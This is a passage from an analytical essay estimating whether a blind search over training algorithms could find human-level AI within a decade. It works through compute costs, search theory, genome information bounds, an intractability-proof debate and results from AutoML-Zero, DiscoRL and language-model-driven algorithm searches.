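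The next table applies these prices to the two budgets and the anchor. Its power and chip estimates are based on a chip that does 10^15 useful FLOP per second and draws one kilowatt including cooling. These figures are rounded and rather generous for the mid-2020s.

| | 10^30 FLOP | 2×10^34 FLOP | Evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime-sized trials | 1 million | 20 billion | 10^17 |
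| Cost at 2025 prices | $700 billion | $13 quadrillion | $7×10^22 |
| Cost at extrapolated 2036 prices | $10 billion | $200 trillion | $10^21 |
| Chips needed to finish in a year | 32 million | 630 billion | 3×10^18 |
| Electricity | 32 gigawatts for a year | Nearly 200 years of world output | About a billion years of world output |

The fivefold trend therefore can't continue to 2036 at anything like these prices. Even with computation getting steadily cheaper, spending on the largest run would have to more than triple every year for eleven years, from roughly $300 million to about twice the world's annual economic output. Even with chips ten times as efficient, the final run would use nearly 20 years' worth of the world's electricity. The trend could last that long only if AI had already transformed the economy, in which case human-level AI would probably have arrived by some other route.

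A budget of 10^30 FLOP looks attainable. At 2036 prices it would cost $10 billion, which a large company could spend, and chips ten times as efficient would cut the power needed to about 3 gigawatts. Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would top out at 1% of the largest national economy. For the United States that is now about $300 billion, which at 2036 prices would buy about 3×10^31 FLOP, or 30 million lifetime-sized trials. These estimates depend on the price continuing to fall for a decade, and such trends call for caution. According to Epoch AI, a well-known OpenAI analysis overestimated the growth of computation in AI, and the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published it.

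Money is no longer a useful measure at the evolution anchor. On the same assumption about chips, the search would use about 10^29 joules, which by Erdil's figure for the energy budget is as much energy as the Earth gets from the Sun in 25,000 years.

### How many generations fit in ten years

A million trials are less useful if they must all run at once, because a search uses the results of one generation to make the next. Byrnes's essay bases its estimate of speed on AlphaStar, whose training took 14 days for 10^23 FLOP. At the same pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, and the simulated learner would live about 80 times faster than a person. Ten years would then allow 26 generations in sequence, compared with 1,000 in Chalmers's miniature search. Spreading 10^30 FLOP evenly over the decade would allow about 40,000 candidates in each generation.

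To fit 1,000 generations into a decade, the search would have to run each 30-year childhood in under four days, about 3,000 times faster than real time. Whether this is possible depends on how well the work divides among chips. A 2015 estimate based on how fast computers can pass signals suggested that the best supercomputers could not quite simulate a brain in real time. Byrnes thinks the estimate is too pessimistic, because most connections in a brain are short and would stay within a single chip. He roughly estimates that this cuts the traffic between chips by a factor of about 1,000.

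Several copies of one learner could also save time by having different experiences at once and then combining what they learned. Byrnes's baseline assumed that a brain's learning method does not permit this. In the comments under *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, a reader objected that animals cannot split and merge themselves, so biology is no evidence about whether their learning methods would allow it. That seems fair, and a search could favour algorithms that do allow it, but it would then have to meet a requirement that evolution never had. If learning required years of handling real objects with a robot, faster computers would not shorten those years. Byrnes thinks this unlikely, because videos, books and virtual worlds can supply most of the experience at any speed.

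Fast growth in computing makes the shortage of generations worse. If the budget grows fivefold every year, about four-fifths of all the computation through the end of 2036 comes in 2036 itself. Only two complete generations of 140 days fit in that year, so nearly all the generations would have run earlier, on roughly the remaining fifth of the computation.

### Arguments that far less would do

Byrnes guessed that finding human-level AI would take 10 to 100 full-scale runs. He compares one human life to one training run, and the genome to the few settings researchers choose before a run. On that view, the many lives in evolution's history were a very inefficient way of adjusting a few settings. The total comes to 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, less than developers used for the largest single run of 2025. Another participant in the discussion put this guess into Cotra's model, kept her other assumptions,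 and got roughly a 50% chance by 2035.

Byrnes said that he based the figure on nothing in particular. More importantly, he assumed that people would guide the search by thinking about the settings, trying them at small scale and working out what went wrong in each run. (He believes OpenAI trained the full-sized GPT-3 only once, having worked out the settings on smaller models.) He later suggested that one or two full runs might be enough, but he assumed that people would already have discovered the brain's learning algorithm and understood how it works. If he is right, reaching brain-level learning takes little computing for people who have made that discovery, but a blind search is supposed to work without it.

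More recently Byrnes has guessed that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, given the right algorithm. One reader replied that a brain has about 100 trillion connections, and that storing one byte for each would take far more memory than such a card has. If Byrnes is right about this too, each trial would take so little computing that a search could run enormous numbers of them, and the argument for blind search would be much stronger. But nobody can check his guess before finding the algorithm.

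The commenter who estimated that a lifetime-sized run costs $200,000 argued more cautiously that once researchers can easily afford many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime, they might find a new kind of AI even if today's language models stall. A second reason was that most of the probability Cotra's lifetime anchor assigns to particular dates falls within the next ten years. The commenter did not think these reasons alone should take anyone above about 25% for the decade. That limit includes everything human experimenters might work out along the way, so the probability for blind search alone must be lower.

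A 2022 forecast reached 75% by 2032 with a model of what its author called cumulative optimisation power. This is the computation a system performs per unit of time, multiplied by how long it trains. The author estimated it for animal brains and AI systems and compared the results with how capable each seems:

| System | Training computation |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| Raven | 2×10^22 |
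| GPT-3 | 3×10^23 |
| Human brain | 10^25 |

The order looks about right, and on the author's projection AI would match humans between 2026 and 2032.

Every system in the comparison already had a learning method that worked. The model explicitly covers only "sufficiently flexible and efficient" networks, so it excludes designs that would learn nothing however long they trained. A blind search would use most of its computing on such designs. The author accepted that new algorithms might be necessary but thought ideas were easy to come by and hardware was expensive. The 2025 run assumed above is already 50 times the model's figure for a human brain. If the model is right, AI probably still falls short of human-level performance because of its algorithms, and the comparison of brains doesn't show how hard better ones are to find.

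### Better uses for the same computation

Someone with 10^30 FLOP to spend does not have to spend it on blind search. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the best known way to turn a fixed amount of computation into capability is to train one big model. Splitting it among millions of small models with slightly different designs would be a waste. (His main subject is the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical sudden leap in an AI system's abilities during training.)

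Most of what an animal learns dies with it, as Shulman noted, and evolution could not avoid this loss. Pope estimates the loss at about 1.2 billion updates over 20 years, assuming a brain updates itself twice a second. AI developers can avoid most of this waste. OpenAI predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and so avoided extensive tuning at full size. Pope also cites a method that nested one learning loop inside another and spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of that inner computation.

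The smaller budget, 10^30 FLOP, could go to a single training run 2,000 times larger than the largest run of 2025, or to a million blind-search trials, each 500 times smaller than that 2025 run. Most of the trials would produce nothing of value, so a company that expects the large model to be useful will train that instead.

Pope's argument depends on known training algorithms continuing to improve with more computation. If they stopped short of brain-level learning no matter how much computation they used, another large training run would achieve little, and searching for a new algorithm would look much better. Pope wrote in 2023 about the best method then known, and his evidence concerns how to improve systems that already work, so it cannot rule out an undiscovered algorithm that beats all the known ones. A company could also do both. If it set aside 1% of a 10^30 computing budget for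 blind search, it could still run 10,000 lifetime-sized trials.

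## How many candidates a search must try

A computing budget limits how many training algorithms a search can try. Whether that number is enough depends on how rare working algorithms are and on whether failed trials help in choosing what to try next.

### Search by chance alone

Suppose a fraction p of all possible candidates would work. One random trial fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

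chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If one candidate in 1,000 works, 1,000 trials have about a 63% chance of finding one, and 3,000 trials have about a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, the search needs about 1/p trials, where p is the fraction of candidates that work.

When successes are very rare, it is easier to write p as 2^−k and say that the search must find k bits. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so finding 20 bits by chance is like correctly guessing 20 coin tosses in a row. At the size of the lifetime anchor, 10^30 FLOP is enough for a million trials, which cover about 20 bits. The budget of 2×10^34 FLOP is enough for 20 billion trials, which cover about 34 bits, so 20,000 times as much computing adds only 14 bits. If the target needs 40 bits, the 20 billion trials have less than a 2% chance of success.

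k measures how rare success is, and it can be much smaller than a program's length in bits. If a program is 1,000 bits long but 970 of them make no difference, the search has to find only the other 30. Still, 34 bits is very little code. Choosing one of the 65 operations that Real and colleagues allowed takes about 6 bits. If each instruction also uses three of 16 memory slots, specifying them takes 12 more, so two instructions need about 36 bits. Many different programs can do the same job, which makes success more common than this estimate suggests, but only experiments can show by how much.

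Someone with no idea how large k is might assign equal probability to every value from 0 to 1,000 bits. A million random trials would then have about a 2% chance of success, and 20 billion would have about 3.4%, so more computing hardly helps when earlier failures don't guide later trials.

Evolution cannot have worked by random trials alone either. The evolution anchor amounts to about 10^31 worm lives, and that many trials would be enough to try every sequence of 103 bits, or roughly 50 letters of DNA. Finding longer sequences must have required selection.

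### What selection adds

In the simplest mathematical model of selection, the target is a string of 1,000 bits and the score is the number of bits that match it. Computer scientists call this problem OneMax. The search starts with a random string and copies it, flipping each bit of the copy with probability 1/1,000. It keeps whichever string scores higher, or the copy if they tie, and then copies that string in the same way.

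*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short argument for how long this takes. Suppose s of the n bits are still wrong. The chance that a copy corrects one particular wrong bit and changes nothing else is at least 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. Any of the s wrong bits will do, so on average an improvement arrives within e·n/s copies. Adding up these waits as s falls to zero gives:

e·n·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ e·n·ln n

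For 1,000 bits that is about 19,000 evaluations. A more precise formula from *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014), as quoted in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), gives about 16,900. Random search would need about 10^301.

This saving depends on the score. Suppose the score is 1 for the complete answer and 0 for everything else, including a string with 999 bits right. Selection then can't favor strings that are closer to the answer. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls this a needle in a haystack and shows that, when the needle could be anywhere, every search method needs to check about half the possibilities on average, which is about 5×10^300 strings for 1,000 bits.

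Most real scores probably lie between these extremes. We can model an intermediate case by dividing the 1,000 bits into blocks and raising the score only when a whole block is right. The table's figures for blocks assume that the search redraws one block at a time at random and is given the block boundaries, which a blind search would not have.

| When the score rises | Evaluations for 1,000 bits |
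|---|---|
| With every correct bit | 17,000 |
| With every correct block of 20 bits | 50 million |
| With every correct block of 40 bits | 3×10^13 |
| Only with the complete answer | 5×10^300 |

The number of trials a search needs depends most on the size of the largest block of bits that must all be right before the score changes. For a target of the same length, 20 billion trials are more than enough with 20-bit blocks but far too few with 40-bit blocks.

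In evolution, fitness seems to have risen in small steps, since a slightly better nervous system helps an animal a little, whether it is a worm or an ape. An engineer's score for candidate algorithms could easily have long flat stretches, where small improvements don't raise it. An IQ test, for example, would give all bacteria the same score. Engineers can fill in the flat stretches with easier tasks, but they then have to know which tasks lead towards brain-level learning.

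Real scores are also noisy. The same training algorithm does slightly better or worse on each run because the weights start at random. Suppose this noise typically shifts the score by as much as ten correct bits would. To detect a one-bit improvement clearly, the simple search would then need to train with each copy about 800 times, which would turn 16,900 evaluations into more than 13 million training runs. Better statistical methods could avoid some of these runs.

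The search also takes time, because the simplest form of OneMax tests copies one at a time. At 140 days per trial, 16,900 trials would take about 6,500 years. Testing many copies at once helps, but the gain per generation is limited. Picking the best of M copies makes any given result at most M times as likely as it is for one random copy, so a search that keeps one survivor per generation gains at most log2 M bits each time. A million trials can therefore gain at most about 400 bits if they are arranged as 26 generations of 40,000 candidates, but up to about 10,000 bits if they are arranged as 1,000 generations of 1,000. This is a good reason to want faster trials as well as more of them, since faster trials allow more generations in the same time. A search can exceed the limit by combining parts of several parents, as Chalmers's did, or by using gradients.

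### What the no-free-lunch theorems say

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible scoring functions. People sometimes take this to mean that no general search method can be any good.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, each of which scores either 0 or 1. There are eight possible sets of scores. If a search tries A and finds that it scores 1, four sets remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C, so the result for A doesn't help the search choose which to try next. The same is true with more candidates, so a method that moves towards higher scores does no better, averaged over all possible sets of scores, than one that moves towards lower ones.

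The No Free Lunch theorems average performance over every possible set of scores and treat each set as equally likely, including the vast majority in which the scores have no pattern. Under that average, if mutation and selection beat random search on some problems, they must lose to it by the same total amount on others. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, insists that nobody should read the theorems as recommending equal weighting. He uses it to show that a search method's performance depends on how well the method matches the problems it meets.

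If the world is orderly, simple scoring functions are more likely than jumbled ones. This rules out most jumbled functions, but not needle-in-a-haystack functions, in which one candidate scores well and all the others score equally badly. As *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* points out, describing such a function takes little more than stating where the needle is. For a 1,000-bit problem, that takes about 1,000 bits, whereas a typical jumbled function would take at least 2^1000. A problem can therefore be simple to describe and still give a search no help. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorems mostly fail when candidates vary continuously, as the weights of a neural network do in theory, but this does not show that any particular search will be fast.

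The theorems also apply to the outer search, which keeps the training algorithm that makes the fewest mistakes on held-out data. Wolpert imagines a scientist who instead keeps the algorithm that makes the most. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does just as well. Wolpert notes that the usual practice of keeping the algorithm with the fewest mistakes rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state formally.

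The theorems therefore weaken the inference from evolution's success, though they do not show that blind search for a brain-level learning algorithm would fail. Evolution succeeded with one combination, DNA as the code and survival as the score. A computer search would use a different code and score, so evolution's record is evidence about that search only to the extent that the two combinations are alike.

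### How many bits a brain-level learning algorithm needs

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or a little under 800 megabytes. This is an upper limit on the information evolution had to find to specify a human, including the brain.

The genome is also far too small to list the brain's connections. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes about 36 bits. A list of 100 trillion connections would need about 4×10^15 bits, more than half a million times what the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. Genes must instead supply compact rules for growing and adjusting connections. Those rules may include a lot besides a method of learning, because many animals can walk, hide or feed within hours of birth.

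The true requirement is probably far below 6.2 billion bits. Selection appears to preserve only about a tenth of the genome, and much of that tenth is used for building livers and bones and for basic cell functions. Many different genomes would also work equally well, and each one makes a blind search more likely to succeed.

Another estimate comes from the limit on how much information selection can add to the genome per generation. If selection keeps the better of two offspring, that limit is one bit. The human and chimpanzee lines split 6 million years ago, or about 240,000 generations of 25 years, so selection could have added about 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) since then. Sexual reproduction can raise this figure because it combines good mutations from different ancestors. Accidental deaths lower it, and much of the selection in that time acted on feet, skin and disease resistance rather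 than intelligence.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Random search, 1 million trials | 20 |
| Random search, 20 billion trials | 34 |
| Selection, 26 generations of 40,000 | At most 400 |
| Selection, 1,000 generations of 1,000 | At most 10,000 |
| Selection since the split from chimpanzees | About 240,000 |
| Part of the genome that selection preserves | About 600 million |
| Whole human genome | 6.2 billion |

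If a brain-level learning algorithm needed even a thousandth of the preserved part of the genome, that would be 600,000 bits, and neither of the selection searches in the table could find it. But it might need far fewer. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes describes learning algorithms as resting on a few simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to turn up again, and that things are often made of other things. If he is right, the algorithm's core might fit into a few hundred instructions. At 18 bits per instruction, 200 instructions take 3,600 bits, which random search could never find but a search of 1,000 generations conceivably could.

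Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion from this simplicity. He argues that automated design suits programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms are fairly simple and take a lot of compute to run, so he expects people to write them by hand. He also distinguishes the brain's learning algorithm from the system that determines what counts as a reward, and thinks engineers could replace the reward system with one of their own. A search for both at once would have to find more bits. His principles are also short partly because they are written in English and rely on concepts the reader already has. A search language of additions and multiplications doesn't include concepts such as "thing".

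That points to a general problem with using the genome as a bound. DNA needs a cell to read it, which the egg supplies. Chemistry folds the proteins, and the womb and the body provide conditions that the genes don't have to describe. After birth, parents and culture supply most of what the brain learns. A computer search starts with none of this. It needs a programming language to interpret the code it tries, as the egg does for DNA, and someone has to provide an environment to learn from. The search does have one advantage over evolution. As Byrnes notes, early humans had no stock of ideas to learn from, and programmers can supply one. But the genome's 800 megabytes limit the size of the algorithm only if the search starts with equivalents of everything else the genes rely on.

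### A claimed proof that learning cannot get there

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that the number of candidates doesn't matter, because no method could learn to be human-like from data in a realistic amount of time. They present this as a mathematical theorem and conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

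They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She wants a program of at most K bits that meets a very low standard:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, and A(s) is what the program does in it. B_s is the set of things a person might do in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random response would pass as human. The program has to beat that chance by a margin ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr. Ingenia needs only a small probability of finding such a program, provided that probability also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

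The other conditions also make her task easier. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and she knows that a suitable program exists. The theorem holds that the task is still intractable, meaning that no method can complete it in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof relies on a puzzle. Someone supplies examples labelled 0 or 1 and promises that either a short, fast program labels them all correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which case is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that no fast method can solve this puzzle, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution. Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the puzzle's examples several times and test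 the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best one clearly beat chance, the first case would have to be true, and otherwise the second almost certainly would be. She would have solved the puzzle quickly, so under the same assumption, her learning method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof switches from one kind of data to another. Dr. Ingenia begins with data about human behaviour, but the contradiction arises only if her method also works on the puzzle's data, which could follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail on the puzzle. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already accepted.

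The original paper supports his point. Its proof sketch starts from an arbitrary instance of the puzzle, and van Rooij and colleagues say that the puzzle has "no special connection to human cognition". The only fact about people that the argument uses is that a program could imitate them.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The same proof then implies that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

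Problems that are intractable in general often have easy special cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is hard in general, but *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* notes that it becomes almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle. Training neural networks is another example. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that deciding whether a network with just two hidden units can fit a given set of examples is, in the worst case, as hard as the route problem, yet people train networks with billions of weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) concludes that the theorem does not make every practical case hard, but that the existence of good weights is no reason to expect a search to find them on a realistic budget.

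One possible repair to the proof is to argue that human behaviour is itself almost arbitrary, because people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, and some algorithms produce output that nobody can learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people write down their intermediate steps, which would make the learning easier if the data included them. Most of the algorithms people carry out may also be known ones, or close to known ones, that a learner could find elsewhere in its data. He thinks a repaired proof would need an exact definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. He also says he has not proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and it might be intractable for reasons unrelated to this theorem.

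Guerzhoy's ImageNet example supports blind search less than it supports machine learning in general. The networks that succeeded in 2012 were convolutional, meaning they look for the same small patterns all over an image. People built in that assumption because it suits photographs. He allows that a learner with the right built-in assumptions might succeed even where a "blind" search would be intractable. The outer search would have to find those assumptions without that help, and neither paper estimates how long that would take.

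The part of van Rooij and colleagues' argument that survives is a fair objection to calling human-level AI inevitable. Anyone who says that a search is bound to succeed in practice needs a method that provably finishes in a realistic time, and nobody has one. The objection is much weaker against someone who thinks human-level AI is likely.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from our own existence. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either those problems thought to be hard have fast solutions, or humans are an exponentially unlikely accident that we notice only because we are here. He would sooner doubt the consensus that the problems are hard than believe in the accident. But we face this choice only if someone first shows that producing such creatures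 is intractable. Evolution had to produce one kind of brain, of one size, in one world, and a theorem about how difficulty grows across all possible data does not determine how many trials that should take.

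## What automated searches have found so far

We can't determine from theory how rare good training algorithms are, but we can measure it experimentally in small cases. The closest thing to a blind search for complete training algorithms is AutoML-Zero, the 2020 Google project whose three-part programs we used as an example earlier. Later searches have found more useful algorithms, but with more help from people and language models.

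### AutoML-Zero

Each candidate program in AutoML-Zero is a list of instructions that act on a small memory of numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers). One instruction might multiply a vector by a number and store the result in memory. Real and colleagues allowed only high-school operations and no calculus, so a program that follows a gradient has to compute the gradient with simpler arithmetic.

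The evolutionary search described earlier starts with empty programs, keeps a population of 100 to 1,000 and draws ten at each step. It usually makes one of these changes to its copy of the best one:

- insert or delete an instruction
- replace all the instructions in Setup, Predict or Learn with random ones
- change one detail of an instruction, such as a constant or a memory slot

To score a program, the search trained it on up to ten tiny tasks and took its median accuracy on examples held back from training. In most tasks, the program had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and dogs, in thumbnail photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10. Half the machines used handwritten digits instead. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which the researchers reduced to between 8 and 256 to speed up training.

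Because the tasks were this small, the search could try a huge number of programs. The main experiments ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, and Real and colleagues reported a speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core. At that speed, one experiment would try between 9×10^12 and 4×10^13 programs. The search ran twenty times faster because it reused scores for programs that behaved identically and abandoned poor programs early. If only one program in 20 had a full test, the experiment still ran at least 400 billion full tests, which is 20 times the number of lifetime-sized trials in the larger budget worked out earlier.

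Real and colleagues measured how rare good programs were by sampling at random. They used a simpler problem, linear regression, in which the program learns to predict a number from a weighted sum of eight inputs. They also made the search much easier by allowing only the operations the problem needed and fixing the number of instructions at the right value. Even so, only about one program in 10 million beat a standard hand-written method. On other trivial tasks, good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12, or about 40 bits.

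Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder. When a small neural network generated the data, only evolution found an algorithm that worked. The researchers credit intermediate discoveries, each of which raised the score a little and gave later mutations something to build on. So, at least on tiny tasks, the score could guide the search toward a working algorithm.

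The experiment with neural-network data also shows how a search can find a learning rule. With a single task, the best program simply had the correct weights written into it. With 100 tasks, each needing different weights, the program had to learn them, and the search found backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight in a layered network contributed to an error. The whole program has 14 instructions. This is impressive, but the researchers had again fixed the program's length and supplied only the operations that a two-layer network uses, so the search had to put the operations in the right order but didn't have to find out which ones it needed.

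A freer experiment gave Predict and Learn 58 operations each and let programs grow to any length. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of objects that the search had not used. Real and colleagues then tested the best program on full-sized photographs, after tuning its constants and spending as much computation on tuning its rivals:

| Test images | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear classifier |
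|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| House numbers | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
| Reduced ImageNet | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Clothing | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The evolved program used several known techniques. It added noise to its inputs, which probably stopped it from memorising them. It calculated a gradient correctly, scaled it to a fixed length, and made its final predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training. It also multiplied pairs of inputs together, which a simple network cannot do directly.

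In further experiments, the search started from the working two-layer network and adapted it to new conditions. When training time was short, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrank during training, compared with 3 of 30 when time was plentiful. When the task had ten categories instead of two, 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate from the average of the weights. Real and colleagues do not know why that helps.

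The results held when the inputs grew about tenfold, but the programming language limited further progress. It cannot express convolution, the technique behind the image classifiers of 2012, and it has no loops or reusable functions, so a search has to discover every extra layer separately. Moving a program to new tasks also took human work. A program might set its learning rate by multiplying two quantities whose product happened to work well on the old tasks, and a researcher then had to find that line and replace it with an adjustable constant.

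AutoML-Zero supports the claim that a search can find learning algorithms without a built-in concept of learning. Its results are much less encouraging about the compute required. If a core does 10^10 FLOP per second, each program used a few million FLOP on average, compared with 10^24 for a lifetime-sized trial. A budget of 10^30 FLOP would cover only a million trials of that size. AutoML-Zero tried about ten million times as many programs and reached only a slightly better two-layer network. A better programming language would make good algorithms less rare, but someone would have to design it.

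### Why random search did well at choosing architectures

Before AutoML-Zero, most automated searches varied only a network's architecture and kept the rest of the training algorithm fixed. In 2019, several comparisons found that elaborate search methods were often only slightly better than picking architectures at random. This seems to favor blind search, since it suggests that good designs are common.

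Good candidates were common in the earlier searches because people had supplied the parts that made them work. The searches combined layers that experts had already refined and trained every candidate by backpropagation, so almost any sensible arrangement would learn something. AutoML-Zero removed the ready-made layers and backpropagation, and random search then worked only on the simplest tasks.

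Better human choices about what to search also greatly reduced the computation needed. Real and colleagues note that in only two years, comparable architecture searches went from needing hundreds of graphics chips to needing one. But a search confined to human designs is less likely to find anything people would not have thought of.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In 2025, Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* in *Nature*. It comes from the same line of work as the gradient-based search by Kemaev and colleagues described earlier, and counts as blind with the same reservation. Its learned rule is called DiscoRL.

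Designers normally choose what a game-playing agent predicts, such as how much reward to expect. Oh and colleagues instead had each agent output extra predictions, which were numbers with no preset meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, took in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produced targets for what the agent should have done and predicted. The agent's weights were then adjusted to bring its actions and predictions closer to those targets. The meta-network started out random, and the researchers used gradients to adjust it so that agents in many different games would earn more reward.

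People supplied the overall form of the rule, the agents' networks, the method of calculating gradients and the games. The selection score was the reward the agents earned. The games need not be complicated. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), trained a rule entirely on toy environments and found that it also worked to some extent on Atari video games. That rule developed its own substitute for the usual estimates of future reward.

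The 2025 project trained one version of DiscoRL, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of games it had not seen, ProcGen and DMLab-30. A later version, Disco103, also trained on those collections. The researchers tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best existing rules on several benchmarks, improved with more varied training games, and still worked for agents with many more weights than the agents used in the search. Some of the predictions it invented gave advance notice of large rewards.

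The search was large by academic standards but small compared with the budgets discussed earlier. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores. At a top speed of about 6×10^13 FLOP per second per core, that is at most 3×10^22 FLOP, or about 3% of the lifetime anchor. Disco57 reached its best rule after roughly 34 billion steps of play.

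Disco103 has performed less consistently in independent tests. Gaspard, an independent researcher, trained small agents for 4 million steps each, some with Disco103 and others with DQN, a reinforcement-learning method that DeepMind researchers designed by hand in the 2010s. DQN did better on four of six games. On Breakout, agents averaged 1.6 points with Disco103, 1.4 with an untrained rule, and 9.2 with DQN. These agents were far smaller than the ones in DeepMind's tests, read the game's memory instead of its images, and had much less time to learn. The result therefore does not contradict the *Nature* paper, but it does show that Disco103 is not always better than DQN.

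A different test favoured the learned rule. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reversed the effect of the controls in Breakout partway through training. Agents using DiscoRL finished on 8.8 points, compared with 5.2 for A2C and 5.3 for PPO, two standard hand-designed rules. However, all these games have a single player. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that cooperation complicates learning, because each thing one agent learns changes the situation its partner is learning from.

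Gaspard also tried to remove the human-designed games, one of the largest human contributions. He used random neural networks to generate simple games, kept 16 that an existing learning method could play better than a fixed routine, and trained a new rule on them from scratch. The new rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games. On the six games that people had designed, it did worse than DQN every time and worse than Disco103 on five.

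That is a modest success for generated environments, which matter to the argument from evolution because a blind search otherwise needs people to build its environments. But it was one run with about 150 times less experience than Disco57 had, so the weak results might come from the games or from the smaller amount of experience. Gaspard also designed the games' general structure and rewards, and used a human-made algorithm to choose which ones to keep, so the games were only partly left to chance.

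### Language models that propose the changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, replaces random mutations with edits from a language model. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle it shares with similar systems. A search procedure picks some earlier programs, the language model reads them and writes a new one, and an evaluation program scores the result. AlphaEvolve keeps the best program of each kind and lets several populations develop separately. People choose the search procedure, state the problem and supply the evaluation program.

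AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems. These are real discoveries, and there is little question of whether they hold at larger scale. If the problem is to pack circles into a square, for example, the evaluator can check the packing itself. Results from a search for training algorithms are harder to trust, because a rule that does best on a small task may do worse than others on a large one.

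*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* applies this kind of search to learning rules. The researchers fixed the agent's network, the basic training loop and the method for applying gradients, and had the language model rewrite the code that calculates what each agent should learn from its experience. They expected random edits to rarely work, because the parts of a reinforcement-learning program are so interdependent that even a small change can break it.

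The researchers scored each new rule on five small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. They used each rule to train five agents per problem, 25 in all, and based its score on the best result each agent reached at any point in training. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics chips, and each run lasted ten generations.

After the search, a language model suggested ranges for each rule's settings, and the researchers tried values within those ranges. They describe the finished rules as competitive with well-known human designs, including DQN and PPO. This is notable because the search could not use several of the ideas those designs depend on. However, small control problems are poor evidence of how a rule would perform with much larger agents.

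Other searches in 2026 tried to improve the training of language models themselves. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) provides one of the clearer measurements. It started from a working training program and an automatic research loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In the loop, a language model edits the program, trains a new model for five minutes and checks its score. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unfamiliar text, so lower is better.

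The starting program scored 1.007. Karpathy's original loop lowered the score to 0.977, then stalled after about 255 runs. The new system, on the same type of chip and with the same five minutes per run, reached 0.934, an improvement 2.4 times as large. On newer chips, it reached 0.902 in 59 runs, compared with 0.926 and 0.927 for two rival systems. The gains came from processing more text in five minutes or learning more from each piece of it. Both are useful, but a change that helps in the first five minutes might not help a model that trains for months.

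### Scores from small, quick tests

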